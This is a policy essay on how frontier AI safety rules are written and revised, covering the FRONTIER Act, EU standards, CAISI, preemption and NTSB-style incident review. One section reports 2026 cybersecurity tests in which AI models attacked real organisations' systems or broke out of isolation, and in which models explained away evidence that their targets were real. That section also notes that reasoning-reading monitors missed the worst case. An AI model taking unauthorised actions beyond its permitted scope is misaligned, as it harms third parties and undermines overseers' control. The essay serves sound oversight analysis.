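
A legislature has the best claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. But detailed technical rules go out of date quickly, and King adds that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate if customers' changes to it come to matter more. This is a good reason to keep test scores out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out decisions such as who can halt a release, because those do not become outdated when models improve.

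Delegating to an agency has become legally riskier. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress therefore has another reason to grant powers expressly, as the FRONTIER Act does for the minimum content of safety frameworks.

Whoever develops the test methods also influences when a duty can start. Khan found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist.

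### Federal rulemaking

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules. They cover the minimum content of frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and the criteria for what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. The Under Secretary must use *notice and comment*, the ordinary federal procedure for making rules.

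Agency staff write a proposed rule. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews it, usually for up to 90 days. The agency then publishes the proposal and takes public comments, often for 60 days. It must answer the important comments, send the final version back to the White House, and normally wait at least 30 days after publication before the rule takes effect.

Two full-length White House reviews and a 60-day comment period would take 240 days, more than the 180 days the bill allows. If each of these three steps took 30 days, the Under Secretary would have 90 days left to hire staff, write the rules and answer the comments. The bill saves some time by letting the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote.

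Few agencies write rules as fast as the FRONTIER Act requires. The Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. A closer comparison is the rule that stopped companies from using federal semiconductor subsidies to expand in China. Congress passed the underlying law in August 2022, and the Commerce Department issued the final rule about 13 months later, in September 2023. That is more than twice as long as the FRONTIER Act allows for three sets of rules that are harder to write.

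A missed deadline would delay some of the bill's duties but not others. Large developers must publish frameworks a year after enactment even if the minimum requirements are late, so at first they could have only the statute's brief list to follow. Verifiers cannot start work without licences, so late licensing rules would delay the whole verification system.

Congress could let the Under Secretary issue *interim final rules*, which take effect at once and are revised after the agency receives comments. These rules would suit the framework requirements, because a company can rewrite a document fairly cheaply. They would suit verifier licensing less well, because an organisation might hire staff to meet licence conditions that changed six months later.

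### The two European routes

The EU convened a drafting group to write its Code of Practice on general-purpose models. It asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write *harmonised standards* for its separate rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two projects had almost the same deadline.

| Step | Code of Practice | Standards for high-risk systems |
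|---|---|---|
| Work begins | September 2024 | Commission's request, May 2023 |
| Deadline | 2 May 2025 | 30 April 2025 |
| Completion | 10 July 2025 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | Originally August 2026 for most systems |

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the Code. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs, who wrote a first draft by 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. They issued further drafts in December and March. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and member states endorsed it on 1 August. The Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until 2 August 2026, about 22 months after the process began.

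The chairs worked quickly partly because they did not need everyone's agreement. This gave a few unelected experts a lot of influence and made access to them valuable. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the chairs had held separate workshops for companies that build the models, while most other participants had fewer chances to discuss the text. The drafters needed to know what the companies could do, but the AI Office could have published a record of each workshop so that others could answer the companies' arguments.

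CEN and CENELEC work by consensus among national delegations. A committee writes a draft, national bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission checks the result before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. In October 2025, six months after the deadline, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip some formal votes to finish sooner. Even on the new schedule, the work would take about three and a half years.

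In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, partly because the guidance was not ready. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later and linked the new dates to the availability of standards. A legislature that makes a duty wait for a standard gives companies on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that about 55% of the committee members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. That share does not show that anyone stalled on purpose, since so many experts are slow to reach consensus anyway.

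The EU Act has a safeguard against this problem. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. An American statute that relied on a standards body could likewise let an agency take over after a fixed date.

### How a technical standard gains legal force

A government can make a standard compulsory by referring to it in a law or regulation. US agencies have done this thousands of times, including for ladders and pipelines. They must name a particular edition, so when the standards body publishes a new one, the old edition stays in force until the agency completes another rulemaking. This keeps private committees from changing the law by themselves, but it could leave AI developers following a test known to be obsolete.

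Another method is a *presumption of compliance*. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have met the legal duty unless someone shows otherwise, and other companies may meet it in their own way. EU harmonised standards work like this. Suppose a standard requires 300 attempts to defeat a safeguard, and a developer's safeguard withstands them all. A regulator who thinks 300 is too few would have to challenge the standard or find other proof that the model is unsafe, so who sets the number matters almost as much as who writes the statute.

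The FRONTIER Act's requirement is weaker. A developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates "widely-accepted" practices, but the developer chooses which ones to adopt.

California's SB 53 contains a narrow form of presumption. The state's emergency office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows it meets the state's reporting duty. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom for a much broader presumption, which would treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California would then have accepted a text that its legislature could not amend.

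Public access is also a problem because standards bodies often fund their work by selling the documents. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, costs about 200 Swiss francs. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to release four that campaigners had requested. In 2023, a US federal appeals court allowed a nonprofit to post standards that agencies had made law, because its use was noncommercial. Neither decision guarantees that every binding standard will be free to read. A legislature could give legal force only to standards that anyone can read free of charge, and compensate the standards bodies for lost sales.

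### The role of CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Besides its voluntary testing of models, it develops measurement methods, compares American and foreign models, and publishes guidance. It cannot license verifiers, fine developers or block a release, and King points out that it lacks the legal authority to regulate. The Commerce Department created it by its own decision, so a future secretary could reorganise it without Congress's approval.

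The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have changed this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would have established CAISI in law, let CAISI license verifiers, and authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the usual civil service scale. CAISI's standards would have remained voluntary.

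In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. The draft offered $100 million, at least ten times as much. If half of that were spent on computing and each employee cost $400,000 a year including overheads, CAISI could employ 125 people. That would cover the 37 reviewers needed for 45-day reviews of 30 models a year, but only half of the 250 needed for ten-month reviews. The draft would also only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

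The July bill moved licensing to the new Under Secretary. King supports this division, in which CAISI supplies shared methods and other officials make the decisions. Companies may show more to a laboratory that cannot punish them, but the people who understand a test best might have no say when the government decides whether a model has failed it. The SAFE AI Act would instead give CAISI some regulatory powers.

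Congress may give CAISI other tasks. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop later models by themselves. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. To do this tracking well, CAISI would need access to the companies' research, but its present agreements are voluntary.

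### Industry influence on the text

California's SB 1047 is the clearest documented case of a company changing an AI safety bill. An earlier version would have created a state agency for frontier models and let the Attorney General seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the legislature asking it to remove both provisions. In August, legislators dropped the agency and limited penalties largely to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

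The sequence of events leaves little doubt that Anthropic influenced the text, but it doesn't show whether that influence made the bill worse. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules and that companies should bear the consequences if their own plans failed. The change also meant that a company with a very poor plan faced little risk of a fine until something went wrong.

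Evidence about OpenAI's influence in Europe is less direct. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in a paper that GPT-3, one of its early language models, was not a high-risk system in itself. Earlier drafts of the law had suggested treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk, but the text the European Parliament later approved did not. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

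Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026. According to Hashim, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

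Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law displacing state rules should at least let the federal rules evolve. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security and its ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, where he thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act.

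Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

The court requirement reasonably guards against political misuse of a power to halt models, and Hashim himself says a capricious executive branch has targeted Anthropic. But the FRONTIER Act addresses this danger by letting the government act first and defend its final order in court later. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, waiting for a full hearing could do more harm than mistakenly suspending the model for a few weeks. The ban on federal standards is harder to defend because it would stop even a careful agency from correcting a weak test.

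Industry ideas can also reach a statute openly. King traces the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers partly to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Under that proposal, governments set goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. The idea's origin does not make it wrong, but legislators should ask who gains from each detail. Legislators could require companies to publish any bill text they send to a lawmaker, so that critics can read it without waiting for a leak.

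### From a freeze on state laws to a federal floor

*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. A federal *ceiling* stops states from setting stricter rules, while a *floor* sets a minimum that they may exceed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a March 2026 framework, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers.

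The June draft of the Great American AI Act made a similar division. For three years, it would have displaced state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call cited a document from Trahan's office saying that the draft would displace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, California's law on publishing summaries of training data, and part of California's law on marking AI-generated content. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

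The July FRONTIER Act was narrower in subject but had no end date. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside checks on that risk, and incident reporting. The state legislators' letter and other criticism of the June draft clearly had some effect, which shows that lobbying by people outside the companies can also change a bill.

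The word "new" is ambiguous. King reads the clause as displacing new state laws, while Hashim's comparison with the Anthropic draft implies that the clause would also displace existing ones. The bill stops states from adopting such obligations and from enforcing them, which supports Hashim's reading. An obligation could also be "new" because it goes beyond the federal act, whenever it was adopted. Congress could settle this by naming the state laws it means to displace.

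The clause on incidents is also probably broader than its sponsors intended, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" even when there is no catastrophic risk and the model is not a frontier model. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of a small diagnostic model report errors that injured patients, although it could still require hospitals to report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that drafting problems could extend the bill's preemption to patient and consumer safety.

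The group also objected to the timing, because preemption would begin immediately while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. If the clause displaced existing laws, California's framework duty could end on the day the president signed the bill, a year before the matching federal duty began. A better clause would displace each state duty only when its federal counterpart takes effect.

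Stan reported that in September Senate negotiators still planned to override state AI laws, in the same draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic's October draft would have displaced the three states' frontier laws and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. By early December, none of the three main bills displaced stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

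### One national rule or a floor

Supporters of a single rule point out that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan argued that the risks cross state lines and that a law written by both parties would last longer. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the argument that consistent standards reduce fragmentation and support innovation.

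King distinguishes state laws that duplicate one another from laws that conflict. Duplication costs money but rarely makes compliance impossible. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. If 20 states each added $1 million a year in paperwork, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.4% of that revenue on it. Conflicting laws would be worse. If one state required developers to publish the results of a biological test and another forbade it, a company could not satisfy both by following the stricter law.

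Another argument for a national rule is that only Congress can give every affected voter a say. If California requires a safeguard, developers will probably also build it into the model they sell in Texas, where residents have no vote for California's legislature. The Supreme Court accepted a similar effect in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California.

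The case for a floor rests mainly on the states' record so far. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws while Congress passed none, and Illinois added the audits that California had left out. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling" and keep states from addressing new harms. A ceiling would also keep states from stepping in when a federal agency loses its funding or its leaders decide not to enforce the law, which is when state action would be most useful.

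The Clean Air Act is a compromise between federal and state control. California can ask for permission to set stricter rules for new cars, and other states may copy California's rules but cannot write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards. For AI, Congress could remove most of the duplication by setting common definitions and a single incident form, while letting states demand stronger safeguards or more frequent audits. Limiting those stronger demands would be easier to justify once federal standards were in force and an agency had shown that it could update them.

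## Revising the standard after incidents and investigations

The people who write the detailed rules will get some of them wrong, and an incident is often the first sign of which ones. Turning an incident into a better rule takes several steps, but AI laws so far provide for the first and for an occasional review, with very little in between.

### From event to amended rule

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
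|---|---|---|
| Report | The developer tells the regulator | Nobody notices the event, or the law does not cover it |
| Triage | Officials choose which reports to investigate | A flood of minor reports hides a serious one |
| Investigation | Investigators collect records and interview staff | The developer has deleted the logs or the model |
| Finding of cause | Investigators explain why the event happened | They stop at the first plausible explanation |
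| Recommendation | They propose a change | The proposal is vague, or covers only one company |
| Official response | The regulator accepts or refuses, with reasons | The regulator never answers |
| Amended requirement | The regulator changes the rule | Rulemaking takes years |
| Check | Someone measures whether the change helped | Officials treat adoption of the rule as success |

A process with this many steps fails easily. If each of the first seven steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 48% of the incidents that should change a rule will change one (0.9^7).

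AI policy has focused mostly on the first step, collecting and sorting incident reports. Ziosi and her co-authors list triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. Volunteers and researchers have built several public databases of AI failures, partly in imitation of aviation. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that these databases have no investigators, so they mostly record what journalists found.

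They also tend to sort incidents by harm, which is little help to someone writing a rule. An agent that deletes a company's files and one that leaks a patient's records may have failed for the same reason, such as a password with too many permissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes recording how each agent was built, which mechanism failed and what controls were in place, so that a regulator could find incidents with the same cause.

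### The National Transportation Safety Board

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation crashes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the board has no regulatory powers, so the FAA, the aviation regulator, has to issue any new rule. The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975. Its investigators go to the crash site, read the flight and maintenance records, and interview staff.

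Keeping air crash investigators separate from the regulator matters because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. An agency that approved a faulty design has a reason to blame the pilot. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

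The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines join an investigation as "parties" because they know their own equipment best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself.

By law, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation to the department within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations to governments, companies and others, and by its own count recipients have acted favourably on roughly four in five. This is a high rate for a body that can't compel anyone to act, but it slightly overstates the system's success. The board presumably avoids making some recommendations it knows would be rejected, and the rate doesn't reflect whether recipients took weeks or years to act.

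The midair collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, illustrates both the NTSB's influence and its limits. About a year later, the board adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including one that the FAA require equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are (NTSB, 2026). A Senate bill on the subject fell one vote short in the House in February 2026, according to The Independent's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026).

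In a letter published by the NTSB, the board then told House leaders that it could not support their weaker bill because it was "not fully responsive" to the recommendations. House members rewrote the bill with the board's help, though PBS reported that victims' families still wanted stricter deadlines. In late July, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) described a standoff that had lasted months. Lawmakers announced a new bill on 7 December, according to AP's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Congress still had to vote more than ten months after the board adopted its recommendations.

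### One crash and the rules that followed

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The aircraft had slowed until it was close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. When a warning device shook the captain's controls, he pulled back when he should have pushed forward, which made the stall worse.

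| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2009 | FAA proposes a broad update of airline training, a month before the crash |
| 12 February 2009 | The crash |
| 2 February 2010 | NTSB adopts its report and recommends better stall training |
| 1 August 2010 | Congress orders the FAA to finish the training rule |
| 12 November 2013 | FAA publishes the final rule, about two years after Congress's deadline |
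| 12 March 2019 | Deadline for airlines to provide the new stall training |

The investigation took less than a year, and the remaining steps took nine years. The delay came after everyone knew the cause, so a faster investigation would have made little difference.

The same law required almost all airline pilots to have a full airline licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. The NTSB had not recommended this. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 2,000 hours, so the rule would not have stopped either of them from flying. Supporters reply that the captain had far fewer hours when Colgan hired him. The requirement still took effect in 2013, long before the training that addressed his mistake, probably because a number of hours is easier to write into a statute than a good simulator exercise.

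American passenger airlines did not have another crash on that scale until January 2025. But most of that period came before the 2019 training deadline, so it is weak evidence that the training worked.

### Confidential reports, and a weaker board

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

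The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the system in 1976. NASA staff remove names from the reports and warn the FAA and the industry about hazards. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents do not qualify. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

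AI companies could use a reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots, since their engineers may know about a dangerous shortcut in testing long before it causes an incident. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, modelled on existing reporting systems and probably run by NIST, the federal standards institute. The main difficulty is anonymity. NASA removes names from reports, which helps hide a pilot because thousands fly the same route, but it would not hide an engineer if perhaps a dozen people run a particular kind of test at one of five companies.

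The Chemical Safety Board has nearly the same design as the NTSB but much less effect. It has investigated industrial chemical accidents since 1998 but cannot issue rules or fines. Worker safety officials must answer its recommendations within 180 days. In 2006 it reported that combustible dust explosions had killed 119 workers in 25 years, and it recommended a national standard. In February 2008, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration began work on a standard in 2009, dropped it in 2017 and has never issued one.

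A duty to answer recommendations therefore achieves little if the regulator can answer and then do nothing. The NTSB has several advantages over the chemical board. Air crashes get intense publicity, members of Congress fly every week, and the NTSB has about ten times as many staff. An AI board would start small and investigate events that most voters cannot picture, so it might well be less like the NTSB than like the chemical board, which the White House proposed closing in its budget for 2026.

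### Review clauses in AI laws

| Law or bill | What officials must review | Does an incident trigger the review? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yearly advice on key definitions; yearly anonymised incident summary | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Minimum rules for safety frameworks, every year; yearly anonymised incident report | No |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office encourages updates to the Code of Practice "as appropriate" | No |

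California's two yearly documents come from different offices, and neither office has to propose changes to what a safety framework must contain.

The federal bill, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, comes somewhat closer. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must read every incident report from a developer and may order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. But the bill would not create an investigation board, give the Under Secretary a general power to interview a developer's staff after an incident, or require anyone to say publicly what an incident revealed about the rules.

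Suppose the bill had been in force in 2026 and the Under Secretary had finished the yearly review on 1 July, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The next review would have been due by 1 July 2027. If White House review and public comment then took their usual time, an amended rule would take effect in late March 2028. The Under Secretary could start earlier, but the bill doesn't require it.

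The EU's provisions for revision are strongest at the level of the individual company. A signatory to the Code of Practice must reassess its framework early if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The Code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples, including those involving similar models from other companies. An incident at one company can therefore oblige its rivals to reassess their own frameworks, which no American law requires.

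Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST, with members from the security agencies, the Treasury, AI companies and outside groups. The board would develop tests and best practices and reassess them "periodically", with no fixed date. The bill would also let anyone voluntarily report an event that materially increased a risk, even if nobody was hurt. A House Science Committee bill (2026) is even more cautious and would have NIST gather interested groups to consider a voluntary system.

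*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a proposal closer to the NTSB. The proposal has a recent precedent in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. In a 2024 report, that board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a breach of its email service. The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. It could do so without a vote in Congress because an administrative order had created the board. An AI board should therefore be established by a statute that gives its members fixed terms and the power to demand records.

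The 2025 incident-regime paper goes further by proposing that one government agency both investigate incidents and require companies to carry out its security recommendations. This would avoid a delay like the nine years that followed the Colgan report. But under the FRONTIER Act, the agency that investigated would also have written the framework rules and licensed the verifier that missed the problem. Congress could keep the investigators separate and give the Under Secretary 90 days to adopt each recommendation or publish reasons for refusing.

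### The security-test incidents of 2026

AI companies test how well their models can hack, usually by giving a model a fictional target inside a closed practice network. In 2026 several models attacked real organisations instead. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and urged other companies to search their own records. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and in September The Indian Express reported one involving Google's Gemini.

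Anthropic's later investigation is the most detailed. The company's July search had covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, according to TechSpot. In August, while collecting material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, staff came across a set of records the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

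In September, Anthropic published its account of the causes. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. The instructions also did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

The models' own behaviour contributed too. They tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they pursued their task even when it could harm others, which it calls recklessness. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers replayed the most worrying incident from several points with clearer signs that the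 targets were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The company could not find a single root cause in its training, but it found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Its testing before release had not shown how severe the problem was.

A regulator that acted on the July explanation would have written a rule about network settings. Based on the September explanation, it would also need rules about how models behave when those settings fail.

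### A rule that would follow

A first draft could deal with the test environment, where the cause is clear and the remedy is cheap:

*Before a developer or its contractor runs a test in which a model may attack computer systems, a person who did not build the test environment shall try to reach outside systems from inside it, with at least the access the model will have. The developer shall repeat an automatic check at the start of every run, tell the model which systems it may enter, and use a monitor that stops the run if the model contacts any other system.*

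The draft covers contractors because a contractor built the environments in all four Anthropic cases. The check at the start of every run is there in case someone changes a setting after the first inspection. A statement telling the model its limits is worth including but is not enough. One model became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added signs that an attack was unauthorised, but clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference to another.

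The monitor should judge what the model does and give little weight to its explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but these missed the worst incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

| Incident | State of the test environment | Would the isolation check have prevented it? |
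|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four | Connected to the internet by mistake | Very probably |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolated, but the models broke out | Only if the person checking had found the same way out |
| UK AI Security Institute | Connected on purpose | No |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the British case, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. A rule requiring isolation for every test would forbid such work, although some dangers appear only on a real network. The draft could instead allow a connection if the developer lists the addresses the model may reach, blocks all others, and has someone watching who can end the run.

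The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, which is normal when testers want to know the worst a model can do. Requiring those safeguards during tests would have prevented some of the incidents but ruined the measurements, so it would be better to require that tests be isolated.

### Evidence that the rule worked

The number of new incidents is a poor measure of whether the rule works. The six incidents in 141,006 runs, about four in 100,000, involved one contractor and much the same mistake, so they would have stopped once the contractor fixed its settings, with or without a rule. A year without incidents would therefore be weaker evidence for the rule than a simple calculation suggests. If the rule had no effect and runs were independent, another 141,000 runs would have only about a 0.25% chance of producing no incidents, but the shared cause means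 the runs were not independent. The count may also rise at first, because developers that monitor every run will notice more incidents.

Inspectors could learn more by planting faults. Without warning, they could open a harmless outside connection in 60 randomly chosen test environments and see how many the developer's check finds. If the check found all 60, inspectors could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such faults. A developer could also report how many runs had an unplanned connection, whether or not the model used it. That figure is available within weeks, without waiting for an attack.

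Neither measure would show whether the models had become less reckless. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as a simulation. In it, the model from the worst case did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is encouraging, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so it is still uncertain whether they would behave better on a real network. A standard could require developers to repeat this kind of test on every new model and report the result, without yet setting a pass mark.

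### Why AI incidents are hard to learn from

Regulators will have few cases, mostly from companies that look for them. Anthropic reported four incidents after searching hundreds of millions of records. Until every developer has to search in a comparable way, companies' incident counts will differ more because of how diligently they search than because of their models.

For now, developers also investigate themselves. Anthropic's corrected account is a point in its favour, since a company trying to protect itself could have kept the July version. But the fourth incident was found only because the company was preparing records for an outside investigator, METR. Their agreement gives METR at least eight weeks, wide access to records, and permission to interview employees about confidential matters. These are good terms for a private inquiry, but Anthropic chose the investigator and could have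 declined to have one. METR has since placed six staff inside the company, so in a later case it might have to judge a problem that its own staff had missed.

Investigators need developers to preserve evidence of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. A law should also require developers to keep the exact version of the model, so that investigators can rerun it from the moment before its mistake and change one fact at a time, as Anthropic did. Storing a copy of a trillion-parameter model costs perhaps $25 a month.

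Rules written soon after an incident often fit it badly. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A working shutdown system is sensible in general, but it would have done little in that case because OpenAI reportedly did not notice the attack until others had contained it. An easy way to catch this error is to ask whether a proposed rule would have prevented the last three incidents, not only the latest.

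Companies will write guarded incident reports if plaintiffs can use them in court. OpenAI already faces a class action over Hugging Face. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability under the EU AI Act, as aviation does. American law bars anyone from using the NTSB's reports in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still obtain the underlying facts, such as flight data and maintenance records. An AI statute could likewise keep an investigator's conclusions out of court but leave the logs available. If it also kept out the logs, victims would have no way to prove their case. The July FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' assessment reports from public records requests but has no provision on their use in court.

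Models also change faster than investigations finish. The fourth Anthropic incident involved an early version of a model that was already old when anyone noticed, and newer versions of the models in the other incidents existed by the time the September findings appeared. A year-long inquiry like the NTSB's could end with advice about a model nobody uses. Investigators can partly avoid this by making recommendations about things that outlast a model, such as test environments, monitoring and contracts with outside testers. They can also publish the known facts early, as the NTSB does in a preliminary report, usually within about 30 days.

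### Interim orders, automatic triggers and expiry dates

Aviation regulators act on obvious dangers before the final accident report is finished. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft, covering every airline that flew the type. It let them return to service after inspections, while the NTSB's investigation continued into 2025.

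The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could not easily be used this way, because it requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and a badly isolated test network is a smaller danger. Congress could add a modest power to issue interim safety orders requiring every frontier developer to check for and fix a fault that one of them had found. After the July disclosures, such an order might have given each developer 14 days to confirm that its hacking tests were isolated. Officials might act on a first explanation that turns out to be wrong, as they could have done here, but an order limited to checks and simple repairs does little harm in that case.

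An automatic trigger would prevent a regulator from reading a report and doing nothing. For example, if two developers reported incidents with a similar cause within 12 months, the Under Secretary would have to open a review of the relevant rule within 60 days and publish the result. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures would have met that test on 30 July, so the review would have started by 28 September 2026, about nine months before the yearly review in the example above. Companies might describe their incidents differently to avoid triggering a review, so the investigators should decide which causes are similar.

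Interim orders should expire, perhaps after a year, unless the agency confirms them through ordinary rulemaking. An expiry date forces officials to look at later evidence and stops a hurried rule from becoming permanent. But it can also end rules with broad support. The federal programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not act in time, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it. For an AI order, the agency rather than Congress should decide on renewal, and the order should stay in force for up to one more year while the agency finishes a replacement it has already proposed.
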